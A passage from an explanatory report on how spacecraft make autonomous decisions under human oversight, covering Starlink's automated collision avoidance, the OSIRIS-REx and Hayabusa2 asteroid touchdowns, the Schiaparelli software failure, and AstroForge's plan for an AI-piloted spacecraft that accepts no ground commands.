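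probability = R² ÷ (2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the standard deviation of the error in that prediction.

Suppose R is 10 metres and d is 300 metres. If σ is 50 metres, the chance of a collision is below one in a billion. If σ is 200 metres, it rises to about 1 in 2,500. If σ is 1,000 metres, it falls to about 1 in 21,000, because the other object's possible positions are spread over a much larger area. A low probability can therefore mean either a safe pass or poor tracking, so analysts also check the quality of the data before they decide.

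### How a Starlink satellite avoids a collision

SpaceX sends the squadron's messages up to its satellites. It has the squadron screen an unusually large volume around each one, so the messages also cover objects that the satellite might meet only if it changed course. According to Hejduk and colleagues, who include SpaceX engineers, each satellite goes through these steps about every ten minutes:

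1. It works out its position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. If it is going to drift out of its assigned region, it plans a manoeuvre to stay inside.
3. It compares the resulting path with the paths of the other objects.
4. If the risk is too high, it changes its path and checks again until it finds one that is safe enough.
5. It sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

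The satellite can change its routine manoeuvres only if they are more than 12 hours away. Within those 12 hours, only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change the plan.

SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses Starlink, that the satellites plan avoidance manoeuvres "without human input" while people keep "an oversight role", Tesmanian reports. People also set the limits in advance, including each satellite's region and the acceptable risk. Another SpaceX rule, which Arevalo quotes in Tesmanian, is to keep Starlink satellites far enough from the International Space Station that NASA doesn't have to monitor them.

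### A manoeuvre every 76 seconds

In 2022, Starlink satellites planned a manoeuvre if the collision probability exceeded 1 in 100,000, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022). SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in July that the threshold is now 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000. In the example with an uncertainty of 1,000 metres, an operator using the usual threshold would do nothing, while a Starlink satellite would move. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection against poor tracking.

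SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the FCC every six months:

| Period | Avoidance manoeuvres | Per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–November 2024 | 50,666 | 277 | 5 min 12 s |
| December 2024–May 2025 | 144,404 | 793 | 1 min 49 s |
| June–November 2025 | 148,696 | 813 | 1 min 46 s |
| December 2025–May 2026 | 207,152 | 1,138 | 1 min 16 s |

O'Callaghan (2026), in *SpaceX's Starlink dodged 300,000 satellite collisions in 2025*, rounds up the total of 293,100 avoidance maneuvers for the year to November 2025. The headline is misleading because nearly all of those approaches would have ended without a collision even if the satellites had stayed on course. The sudden rise in maneuvers in early 2025 is also hard to interpret. De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, points out that SpaceX lowered its threshold for maneuvering,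 so the satellites began to avoid objects they would previously have ignored.

If an analyst spent half an hour on each manoeuvre at the latest rate, the staffing formula for driverless taxis gives about 24 analysts working at any given time. A company of SpaceX's size could hire them. But they would have little reason to look closely, because they would mostly see messages the satellite had already used, and almost every proposal would be reasonable. The number of manoeuvres is also large partly because the process is automated. A company that paid people to review each one would have a strong reason to raise the threshold and accept more risk.

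### Why the satellites don't wait for approval

A manoeuvre uses fuel, which shortens the satellite's life, and may interrupt its service to users. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* gives the example of a satellite that misses a customer's picture because it has to leave its planned orbit. As a simple rule, moving is worthwhile if

probability of collision × cost of collision > cost of manoeuvre

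If a manoeuvre cost $10 and a collision cost about $33 million, it would make sense to manoeuvre when the chance of collision reached 3 in 10 million. If analysts' time raised the cost of each manoeuvre to $3,300, the threshold would rise to the usual 1 in 10,000. These costs are invented, but they show how cheaper decisions can justify a more cautious policy.

An unnecessary manoeuvre is a low-penalty mistake, but failing to move, or moving into the path of another object, can cause a collision. The satellites therefore need reliable software and good data, even though most of their manoeuvres matter little.

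Requiring confirmation would also set the wrong default, because a satellite that got no answer would keep heading towards the other object, whereas a rover that gets no answer from Earth stays parked. A veto would suit this decision better, because the satellite would move unless someone objected. However, people could examine only a few of the 1,138 manoeuvres made each day.

SpaceX also argues that people may be too slow. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite changed course without warning, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX's *Stargaze* reports that the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of the change being detected, and suggests that requiring human approval might have prevented it from moving in time.

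The slow screening was probably a greater danger than waiting for human approval. The squadron screened every eight hours, so its next screening might have come after the two satellites had passed each other. SpaceX detected the change with Stargaze, a system that uses the star trackers on its satellites to follow nearby objects. With hours left, an analyst on call could have approved a manoeuvre, but only if they saw the request, and SpaceX had already had trouble with that in 2019.

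### The missed message about Aeolus

On 2 September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid SpaceX's satellite Starlink 44. US military data had warned of the close approach about a week earlier. ESA (2019) reports that its team had contacted SpaceX by Wednesday 28 August, and that SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to act. On Thursday evening the probability of a collision passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

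ESA prepared a manoeuvre to raise Aeolus by 350 metres. By Sunday the probability of collision was about 1 in 1,000, and the team sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, about 45 minutes before the predicted encounter, and contacted the ground safely half an hour after it.

SpaceX told SpaceNews that the probability of a collision had been only about 1 in 50,000 when it first corresponded with ESA. A bug in its paging system then kept the on-call operator from seeing the messages about the increase. SatNews (2019) reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had said in May that Starlink satellites would automatically avoid anything the US military tracked. On this occasion, however, both organisations relied on people exchanging emails.

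The missed messages did little harm because SpaceX had already said it would not move Starlink 44, so ESA could plan for the satellite to stay on its predicted path. Silence from the start would have been more dangerous, because ESA would not have known whether Starlink 44 was about to move too, and the two satellites might have moved in the same direction. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, called negotiation by email "archaic" and wanted operators to coordinate automatically.

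### Two fleets that move by themselves

Automatic manoeuvres make a satellite's path harder for other operators to predict. Hejduk and colleagues found that a Starlink satellite in its normal orbit typically manoeuvres within about five hours of settling its plan. Since the squadron screens paths every eight hours, another operator could learn about the manoeuvre only after it had happened. Newman and Hejduk say that operators of satellites with automated manoeuvres need to allow 16 hours for sharing a plan through this system, in case the plan misses one screening.

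NASA and SpaceX agreed that SpaceX would make all the manoeuvres needed to avoid collisions between their satellites, while NASA would announce its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and not change them. This works because NASA's satellites move predictably. If both fleets changed their plans at short notice, one satellite could make a routine adjustment just as the other moved to avoid it.

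NASA faced that problem with Starling, a group of four small satellites that also plan their own manoeuvres and fly close to Starlink's highest orbits. NASA and SpaceX designed a shared computer on the ground that would compare each new path with the others and return the results in less than a minute. They first considered having it reject any path that conflicted with one it had already accepted. But the operator who updated last would then have to move, so an operator could make others move by updating less often. Less frequent updates would make everyone's predictions worse.

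They chose a shared list of risky conjunctions instead. Each entry starts as "none", and either operator can change it to "claimed", meaning that the operator will move its satellite, or "refused". During the Aeolus encounter, SpaceX could have entered "refused" and ESA "claimed" without either needing to find an email. If one operator's systems fail and it claims nothing, the other can see that the conjunction is unclaimed and act.

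The list doesn't ensure that operators share the work fairly. If one operator has to commit 24 hours before the closest approach and the other can wait until 12 hours before, the first may always end up moving. Hejduk and colleagues leave this problem to the authorities that license satellites, which could use the list to check who had moved and who had refused.

NASA and SpaceX scheduled the experiment with real satellites for May to December 2024. They planned to lower the risk threshold artificially so that harmless approaches would trigger the procedure. The design used takeover for these approaches, with people monitoring the procedure and able to switch it off. People would handle any seriously dangerous approach by hand.

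SpaceX has since built a similar service for other operators. It typically returns results in less than a minute, according to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*. In August 2026, SpaceX opened Stargaze and its screening platform to outside satellite operators (SatNews, *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*, 2026).

SpaceX also divides responsibility by time when another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is usually responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still far off, and the Starlink satellite takes over nearer the time. If the other operator doesn't act, or doesn't reduce the risk enough, the Starlink satellite can still move. This is a sensible precaution against missed messages, and the two companies don't have to discuss every encounter.

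### How much risk remains

In the six months to May 2026, SpaceX counted 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. Its filing gives these causes:

- In 12 cases, radar gave inconsistent predictions for the other object. Five of them involved the same object, which has long booms and an elongated orbit.
- In five, newly launched objects entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening or prediction.
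- In two, another operator supplied inaccurate predictions or none.
- In three, an outage at Space-Track, the website that distributes the squadron's messages, delayed a warning.

Human approval would probably not have helped in these cases, because the analysts would have had the same late or unreliable data. When Musk announced the automatic system in 2019, experts objected that a single source of orbital data was not good enough for such decisions. Space-Track's failure to deliver three warnings in time supports their objection, which SpaceX's own tracking system partly addresses.

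Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, thinks SpaceX manages its traffic very well but still expects a collision. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes his estimate that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million. SpaceX could reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision over those manoeuvres would be about 63 percent.

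That estimate is probably too high for recent manoeuvres, since the satellites now manoeuvre when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million. If each manoeuvre left that much risk, the chance of a collision over a million manoeuvres would still be 26 percent. Approaches below the threshold would add a little more. Lewis's argument therefore holds even with a lower estimate. He would keep large constellations in separate orbits, but admits that the first company to occupy an altitude could then keep others out.

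Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, doubts the calculated collision probabilities. Air drag varies with solar activity and cannot be reliably predicted, so he thinks satellites often waste fuel "dodging ghosts". SpaceX's strict threshold makes unnecessary manoeuvres more common. Better tracking would reduce both these manoeuvres and the remaining collision risk, whereas changing the threshold would reduce one only by increasing the other.

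Sgobba also points out that doubling the number of satellites in a region roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. This matters most where different companies share an altitude, because SpaceX can coordinate its own satellites. Before regulators approve a constellation, he wants the company to forecast its manoeuvres and show that its satellites have enough fuel and automation to perform them. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) authorised another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000.

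### What outsiders can check

SpaceX publishes 72-hour predictions of its Starlink satellites' paths, with estimates of the uncertainty, according to Starlink's *Satellite Operators*. Outsiders can check these predictions with independent radar, which can also detect a satellite breaking up. After a Starlink satellite failed in March 2026, the tracking company LeoLabs detected "tens of objects" near it, Aviation Week reports. SpaceX's July filing attributes the loss to a suspected hardware failure.

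The number of avoidance manoeuvres is much harder to verify. Starlink satellites often adjust their orbits daily to stay in position, so observers can't easily tell why a small change happened. *A Networking Perspective on Starlink's Self-Driving LEO Mega-Constellation* describes the onboard manoeuvre system as proprietary. Outsiders therefore rely on SpaceX for the threshold, the counts and the causes of the 22 failures. SpaceX discloses more than most operators, and complains that few others have to publish comparable figures.

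The absence of a collision would be weak evidence that the system works. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, the chance of at least one collision without them would have been only about 6 percent. Some of the risks were certainly higher, but outsiders can't tell how many. If SpaceX published the estimated collision probabilities before and after each manoeuvre, researchers could find out, and could also test Lewis's estimate.

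SpaceX doesn't report in its filing how often its operators stop or change a manoeuvre, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators ever take over from the satellites or only set the satellites' limits.

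## Asteroid touchdowns and a failed Mars landing

Once a spacecraft begins its final descent to an asteroid or a planet, people on Earth can neither take over in time nor make it wait for their approval. An error in those last minutes can end the mission, whereas a Starlink satellite that moves needlessly loses only a little fuel. Operators therefore supervise the descent beforehand by rehearsing it, deciding at agreed points whether to proceed, and setting limits at which the spacecraft must abort by itself.

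NASA's OSIRIS-REx collected about 120 grams of rock and dust from the asteroid Bennu this way in October 2020. Japan's Hayabusa2 had already touched down on the asteroid Ryugu twice in 2019. The European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in October 2016, although its software ran as programmed.

### From the last approval to contact

Bennu was 334 million kilometres from Earth on the day of the touchdown, so a signal took about 18.5 minutes each way. NASA explains that the team sent all the commands in advance and then a "GO" command to start them. NASA (2020) filmed controllers in Colorado sending the "GO" command at 7:29 a.m. local time, about four hours before the spacecraft left orbit (1:50 p.m. Eastern time, according to SatNews) and more than eight hours before it reached the surface.

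NASA's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020) gives the planned sequence:

| Time before contact | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 h 21 min | Fires its thrusters to leave orbit |
| 2 h 56 min | Starts taking pictures for navigation |
| 23 min | Predicts its position and speed at a point called Checkpoint, and adjusts the next two burns |
| 22 min | Checkpoint burn: heads down towards the surface |
| 11 min | Matchpoint burn: slows down and matches Bennu's rotation |
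| 9 min | Predicts where it will touch |
| 1 min | Checks the predicted spot from five metres up, then continues or backs away |

Operators followed the descent through a very slow data link. They could not respond before contact to anything the spacecraft sent in the last 37 minutes. News of the Checkpoint burn reached Earth three or four minutes before the planned touchdown, and even an instant reply would have arrived about 15 minutes after touchdown.

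The planners made most of the descent safe by default. The spacecraft's path to Checkpoint, 125 metres above the site, would miss the asteroid if the burn there failed, according to Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*. After that burn, the spacecraft was heading for the surface and could avoid contact only by firing its thrusters again.

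Bennu's weak gravity made that escape easy. A velocity change of 70 centimetres a second, about half walking speed, was enough for the spacecraft to leave the asteroid even after the worst contact the planners considered. The spacecraft used nitrogen to stir up the surface, and it carried enough for three attempts.

### Matching pictures to known rocks

The original plan was for OSIRIS-REx to measure its distance to the surface with a laser and land within 25 metres of the target. But Bennu was far rockier than expected, and the largest hazard-free areas were no more than eight metres in radius. A laser measures height well but gives little information about sideways position, so when the spacecraft arrived and the team saw the terrain, they switched to a backup system called Natural Feature Tracking, which navigates using images.

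*Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Before the descent, the team built a catalogue of surface features, each with a detailed terrain model. On the way down, the software used these models to draw each feature as it should look, then searched the live image for the best match. If the features consistently appeared to one side of their predicted positions, the software corrected its estimate of the spacecraft's position. A series of these corrections also gave the spacecraft's speed.

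The laser could have independently checked the distance to the ground, but the spacecraft's processor could not handle both systems at once. In *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues recommend that future missions combine the two, which would reduce the need for extremely detailed maps and help expose map errors.

### How the hazard map decided

The chosen site, Nightingale, was 16 metres across and surrounded by boulders the size of buildings. Berry and colleagues expected the spacecraft to touch down within about eight metres of its target, so it could have landed almost anywhere in the site. The team made this risk acceptable by adding a hazard map and a rule for backing away.

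From five metres up, the software predicted the point of contact and the uncertainty in that prediction. It then calculated

chance of unsafe contact = total probability of touching any area marked as hazardous

and would trigger an early back-away burn if the result exceeded a threshold set on Earth. Before the descent, the team expected the prediction to be accurate to 1.27 metres at three standard deviations. With that uncertainty, a predicted point three metres from the nearest hazard would carry almost no risk. At 40 centimetres from a hazard with a straight edge, the chance of touching it would be about 17 percent.

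The choice of threshold involved a compromise:

chance of success = 1 − chance of backing away − chance of unsafe contact

A stricter threshold makes a dangerous contact less likely but also makes the spacecraft abandon more attempts that would have succeeded. In their analysis, Berry and colleagues chose thresholds that limited the overall chance of unsafe contact to 0.5 percent, half of what the mission allowed. People decided how much risk to take, and the software applied their decision to a contact point that nobody could know beforehand.

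On the day, OSIRIS-REx's software calculated a zero chance of unsafe contact. Spaceflight Now's *How OSIRIS-REx will snag a sample from asteroid Bennu* (2020) had described this check as the spacecraft's last chance to abort. The spacecraft went ahead and touched down within a metre of its target and 3.5 centimetres from the predicted point.

Nesnas and colleagues report that the sampling arm sank about 50 centimetres into Bennu, much deeper than expected. The hazard map recorded boulder heights and crater depths, according to NASA's *Natural Feature Tracking*, and neither shows how firm the ground is. The spacecraft escaped because it was programmed to back away after contact whatever happened, with a push chosen for the worst cases.

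### Rehearsals and missed updates

OSIRIS-REx had rehearsed parts of the descent twice. On 14 April 2020 it left orbit, corrected its path using the pictures, made the Checkpoint burn and backed away when it was about 60 metres above Nightingale. On 11 August it added the Matchpoint burn and descended to about 40 metres.

Getzandanner and colleagues report a serious dispute over the second rehearsal. Some of the team wanted to skip it and collect the sample, since the spacecraft would be so close anyway and could abort automatically. Others pointed out that an abort at five metres could disturb the site with thruster exhaust and force a move to the backup site, Osprey. The mission's leaders chose to rehearse, which delayed the first attempt from August to October. The delay was reasonable because the automatic abort protected the spacecraft much better than it protected the site. But neither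 rehearsal went low enough to use the hazard map, so the team first tested that part of the plan in space during the real touchdown.

The team also planned for commands that failed to arrive. It usually sent up a preliminary version of each manoeuvre a week or more in advance, then a final version based on pictures from the day before. If the final version did not reach the spacecraft, one of three preset responses applied:

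- carry out the preliminary version;
- skip the manoeuvre and stay on the current path;
- enter safe mode and fire the thrusters to move towards the Sun, away from Bennu.

Operators chose the response separately for each manoeuvre, after simulating what would happen without the update. When it was safe, they preferred to have the spacecraft carry out the old version or skip the manoeuvre. They reserved the third response for cases where both of these options could lead to a collision, because recovering from that response could take up to eight weeks. They never needed it, but working through the choices told them beforehand what the spacecraft would do if the update did not arrive.

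### Hayabusa2's gates

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, divided Hayabusa2's descents to Ryugu into stages separated by gates, at which controllers decided whether to continue. According to Nesnas and colleagues, the ground and the spacecraft shared control, with the spacecraft controlling its own sideways motion for the last 50 metres.

A slow descent makes such decisions possible despite a long delay. At the first touchdown, in February 2019, a signal took about 19 minutes each way. A spacecraft descending at 10 centimetres a second covers about 230 metres during the round trip. Controllers who see a problem at 500 metres can still stop the descent if they decide quickly, but a command sent in response to a problem at 50 metres would arrive too late.

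Hayabusa2 broke off its first touchdown rehearsal in September 2018, about 600 metres above the asteroid Ryugu, while it still had room to climb away. With the settings then in use, its laser altimeter could not get a reliable reading from Ryugu's very dark surface. The team changed the settings, and in October another rehearsal went down to about 20 metres.

### How Schiaparelli lost its altitude

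ESA built Schiaparelli to test landing technology for a later mission. The lander had a heat shield, a parachute and thrusters to slow it down, but it could not climb away from Mars. Its parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres an hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, reports the findings of the inquiry board that he chaired as ESA's inspector general. The failure developed in these steps:

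1. As the parachute inflated, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a warning that it had reached its limit.
2. While the warning lasted, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth.
3. The software added up this false rotation until its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.
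4. The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software combined it with the wrong orientation and calculated an altitude below the surface.
5. The software found that the radar and its own estimates disagreed. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, as its designers had instructed.
6. Since the calculated altitude was below the limit for the last part of the descent, the software released the parachute.
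7. The thrusters fired for three seconds and shut off. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

The length of the warning mattered most. Engineers expected it to last 15 milliseconds, which would have caused an error of about two degrees at an assumed rate of 150 degrees a second. An error of 165 degrees takes 1.1 seconds to build up at the same rate.

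The false altitude came from a simple formula:

altitude = radar distance × cosine of the estimated tilt

The cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative, so at a true height of 3,700 metres, a tilt of 165 degrees gives a calculated height of about −3,600 metres.

The same number shut off the thrusters. The software was supposed to stop them when the lander had little energy left, which for each kilogram was

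energy = ½ × speed² + gravity × altitude

At −3,600 metres on Mars, the second term is about −13,400 joules. Even at 150 metres a second, the first term adds only 11,250, so the total stays below zero. The lander therefore met the condition for shutting down its engines at once. It also switched to its surface mode and started its instruments while still falling.

Schiaparelli crashed just over two minutes after its parachute opened. A signal from Mars takes about three minutes to reach Earth even when the planets are closest, so no one on Earth could have seen the fault before the crash, let alone corrected it.

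### Errors the designers had not allowed for

The inquiry found that the software had performed as specified. Its designers had prepared for a faulty radar but assumed the estimated orientation was correct. When the two sources disagreed, the software had no rule for checking whether the orientation was wrong. The lander had evidence of the error, because it was receiving radar echoes from the ground and would not have received them if it were upside down.

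Tests had not revealed the problem because they relied on the designers' assumptions. After the supplier delivered the rotation sensor, nobody tested how it behaved at its limit, and engineers could not feed simulated motion into it on the ground test bench. The descent simulation left out how a parachute's area pulses at supersonic speed. NASA specialists later ran their own more detailed parachute model, and in many cases the simulated lander swung too fast for the sensor.

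The project was also short of money and time. It had replaced duplicate electronics with a single set, and pressure to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in planning for failures. Missing a launch window to Mars means waiting 26 months for the next one, so managers have a strong reason to launch before the engineering is finished.

Tolker-Nielsen adds that if the warning had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have noticed the other weaknesses. A successful landing would have shown only that the parachute had not caused an error the software couldn't handle.

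The inquiry recommended several plausibility checks for later landers:

- The estimated orientation must be possible.
- The altitude cannot be negative.
- The altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second.
- The vertical acceleration cannot exceed gravity during the final descent.
- Measurements must roughly agree with the timeline predicted before the flight.

Any one check could miss a similar fault. If the tilt estimate had been wrong by 60 degrees, for example, the software would have halved the altitude to 1,850 metres. A check for negative altitudes would have missed this dangerous error. A comparison with the expected timeline, or a check on sudden changes, would have been more likely to catch it.

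Schiaparelli's software did detect a disagreement, but to survive, the lander also needed another way to land. The board thought the lander could have used its radar to work out which way was down and might still have landed safely. It recommended backup modes of this kind and suggested that future landers might ignore the rotation sensor while the parachute opens.

A check can also reject a true measurement. In April 2023 the first Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace crossed the rim of a crater, and its altimeter correctly showed that the ground had dropped by about three kilometres. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter. The lander ran out of fuel about five kilometres above the surface. Designers therefore have to test such checks against real terrain as well as the faults they anticipate.

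The company's second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025 because its laser range finder produced valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. Plausibility checks, which reject bad measurements, are little help when a measurement is missing.

### Why safe mode can be dangerous halfway down

Spacecraft teams often restrict fault protection during critical events because its usual response, safe mode, requires time to wait. A spacecraft in orbit stays on a safe path while it turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions, but a lander that stopped its braking burn to turn towards the Sun would crash within seconds or minutes.

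Ordinary safe mode could have been dangerous even at Bennu, where the final descent was very slow. Only the head of OSIRIS-REx's sampling arm was meant to touch the surface. If safe mode had turned the spacecraft while it was still falling after the Matchpoint burn, to face the Sun, a solar panel or the spacecraft's body might have struck the asteroid.

If stopping is certain to destroy the lander, carrying on is better even when a real fault makes a crash 90 percent likely. Schiaparelli's designers were right to have the software use the radar despite the disagreement, because the lander could not land without it. But they also let the software keep using the wrong orientation, which was a mistake.

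Engineers can restrict how a spacecraft responds to faults while still detecting them, but each mission phase then needs its own response. For OSIRIS-REx near Bennu, this could mean a burn away from the asteroid, and for Cassini arriving at Saturn, it meant restarting the burn on the backup engine. A safe mode that includes an escape burn might also satisfy the ECSS rule against disabling safe mode for planned operations. During a Mars landing, however, the lander has no safe state to enter until it reaches the ground.

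Casasco wrote in May 2026 that high-level planning during landings is limited to changes of course that engineers have prepared beforehand. ESA is developing software that would also handle unforeseen motion, such as larger disturbances than expected, the kind of problem that caused Schiaparelli's landing to fail.

Two teams have worked in parallel on guidance for Argonaut, ESA's planned Moon lander. One favoured calculating paths before the flight, and the other favoured recalculating the whole path on board. Engineers can inspect each prepared path before launch, but the lander may meet conditions that none of the paths suits. Recalculation can adapt to more situations, but people can approve only the method and its limits in advance because the path will be new.

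## AstroForge's plan for a spacecraft that takes no commands

OSIRIS-REx touched down on Bennu without help because no command from Earth could have reached it in time. AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to fly a spacecraft that gets no commands after it leaves its rocket. The mission, Autonomy-1, is due to launch in early 2027. According to Wall (2026), in *'Without a single command from the ground'*, the spacecraft will orbit the Earth. A command could therefore reach it almost instantly whenever it passed over a ground station, so AstroForge would be giving up takeover and confirmation by choice.

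### Solo and its spacecraft

An AI model called Solo will make the decisions. AstroForge runs it on top of conventional flight software, which is deterministic: the same inputs always produce the same commands. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors, roughly as many readings as NASA's diagnostic software follows on Orion. AstroForge says in a statement quoted in N+'s *Compañía de Minería Espacial Lanzará su Primera Misión Autónoma en 2027* that Solo tracks the spacecraft's condition over time, detects unusual behaviour, chooses a response and coordinates the systems that carry it out.

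Remote Agent did much the same work on Deep Space 1 in 1999, but its operators could switch it off. On Autonomy-1, the only check on Solo would be the flight software beneath it. That software would limit the damage Solo could do only if it rejected dangerous requests, as Perseverance's does when AEGIS or a person aims the laser badly.

The spacecraft will carry COMPASS, an instrument from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that measures the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. It will send telemetry and scientific data to Earth, but neither NASA nor AstroForge will be able to intervene. Matt Gialich, AstroForge's founder and chief executive, has said that the spacecraft may not carry a command receiver, though this could change. The company could still abandon the experiment and rescue the spacecraft if it carried an unused receiver.

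Gialich calls Autonomy-1 the first space mission to run from separation to its end without a command from the ground. This is not literally true, because Sputnik 1 had no command receiver in 1957 and broadcast its signal until its batteries ran down. Unlike Sputnik, which had no decisions to make, Solo must respond to faults and operate an instrument for a whole mission.

Clubic reports that Autonomy-1 will fly on the first launch of Nova, a rocket from the American company Stoke Space. New rockets often fail on their first flight, and a failure before the spacecraft separates from the rocket would leave Solo untested.

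### What Odin's loss supports

AstroForge argues that deep-space missions have limited communications and need expensive ground stations and specialist teams, and that operating this way gets harder as the number of spacecraft grows. Clubic cites OSIRIS-REx, which about a hundred operators ran in eight-hour shifts. AstroForge has raised $56 million in total, so it could not afford many teams of that size. It could share one team among several spacecraft, much as Waymo shares remote workers among its taxis, but it would still need antennas to reach each spacecraft.

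The company also had a bad experience with Odin, a small probe it launched on 26 February 2025 to photograph an asteroid in preparation for a mining mission. AstroForge's *Odin't* reports that the company built the probe in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and launched it despite knowing of some problems.

The first planned contact, through a ground station in Australia, went badly. A power amplifier at the station broke, Gizmodo reports. The antenna was also set to the wrong polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves it handles. AstroForge said in an update quoted by IFLScience that it had no idea why, since it had already run a live test on site. The company picked up a carrier signal, the plain radio wave on which a spacecraft sends its data, but The Space Review reports that it contained no telemetry. The last contact came 20 hours after launch, according to *'I think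 we all know that hope is fading.'*, an article from that weekend. About a week after launch, AstroForge had almost given up.

A spacecraft that needed no commands would have avoided only some of this trouble. A ground station normally uses its power amplifier to transmit, so a broken amplifier blocks commands but not telemetry. The wrong polarisation weakens both transmission and reception, so AstroForge would have struggled to hear Odin however independent the probe was.

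The decisive fault may also have been on the spacecraft. *Hope is all but lost for private asteroid probe in deep space* (2025) reports the company's leading theory that the solar panels did not deploy properly, although AstroForge had said two days after launch that they were generating power. Solo might have detected a power shortage and turned a partly open panel towards the Sun, but it could not have repaired a broken hinge.

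Odin is therefore stronger evidence for improving telemetry than for removing commands. AstroForge had to guess at the cause because it never received a full report of the probe's condition. Engineers on Autonomy-1 will depend even more on what the spacecraft sends, since they can't request another reading.

### What shadow mode can test

Before giving Solo control, AstroForge plans to run the software in shadow mode on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, which won't carry out Solo's decisions. Engineers on the ground will keep control and can later compare Solo's choices with their own.

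Aerospace America reports that the 200-kilogram DeepSpace-2 will travel with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third Moon-lander mission. After separating from the lander, it will swing around the Moon and fly for three to nine months to one of about 28 asteroids that may be metallic. Clubic adds that the spacecraft will try to photograph the asteroid and perhaps land.

A flight of several months is a good way to measure false alarms. If Solo checked 2,500 sensors once a minute and wrongly flagged one reading in a million, it would raise between three and four false alarms a day, or more than 300 in three months. These are harmless in shadow mode, but if Solo were in control, each might lead it to switch off healthy equipment. Shadow mode can also show whether Solo reaches its decisions in time on the real processor, and whether it ever proposes something plainly dangerous.

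It can't show where those decisions would have led, because at every step

next situation = result of (present situation, the engineers' action)

Solo's proposal doesn't appear in that relation. If the battery gets cold, Solo might propose turning on a heater, but the engineers turn the spacecraft towards the Sun instead. Solo then receives readings from the turned spacecraft and never has to deal with the power the heater would have used.

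Small errors can look harmless for the same reason. If Solo's control added 0.1 degrees of pointing error each minute, the spacecraft would be six degrees off target after an hour unless Solo detected the drift. In shadow mode, every proposal would still look almost right because the ordinary controls keep correcting the aim.

A shadow test can also underestimate a system. InnoCube's network regained control after a reaction wheel stopped responding, but a shadow test could not have revealed that ability because the network would not have been controlling the wheels. Solo may likewise be better at recovering from its own mistakes than its individual proposals suggest.

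Engineers can fill part of the gap by starting a simulator from the recorded situation, applying Solo's choice and letting the simulation continue. This tests a chain of decisions but, as with Schiaparelli, only against faults and behaviour that the engineers thought to include.

Real faults may be too rare to show whether Solo handles them reliably. If five occurred on DeepSpace-2 and Solo proposed a good response to each, that would be encouraging, but a system that mishandled 45 percent of faults would have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same. When the engineers chose a different response from Solo's, nobody would know for certain whether Solo's would have worked.

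The US Air Force Research Laboratory reports using shadow mode the other way round, with a neural network controlling a satellite in orbit while the protective software ran in shadow mode. Within that software, a watchdog checked for situations in which nobody had verified the network, and a guardrail checked whether the satellite was approaching safety limits. The engineers could see how each would have responded, but neither could interrupt the network, so the flight could not test whether an interruption would have left the satellite safe.

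AstroForge plans to go from shadow mode, in which Solo controls nothing, straight to a spacecraft on which nobody can overrule it. A more cautious plan would include a step in between. Würzburg's engineers first ran their network during live passes, then let it operate for 15 minutes at a time. AstroForge could similarly let Solo carry out minor decisions on DeepSpace-2, such as when to take a picture, while engineers stood ready to stop it.

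### DeepSpace-2 is still waiting

DeepSpace-2 had apparently not flown by mid-November 2026. In June, when AstroForge announced that it had finished assembling the spacecraft, Gialich expected it to launch that year. But DeepSpace-2 can't leave before the lander it travels with, and Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that NASA lists that mission, IM-3, for early 2027. Zacks' *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* (2026) gives the target as March or April. Intuitive Machines has had to schedule the lander around the completion of a relay satellite that will fly on the same mission.

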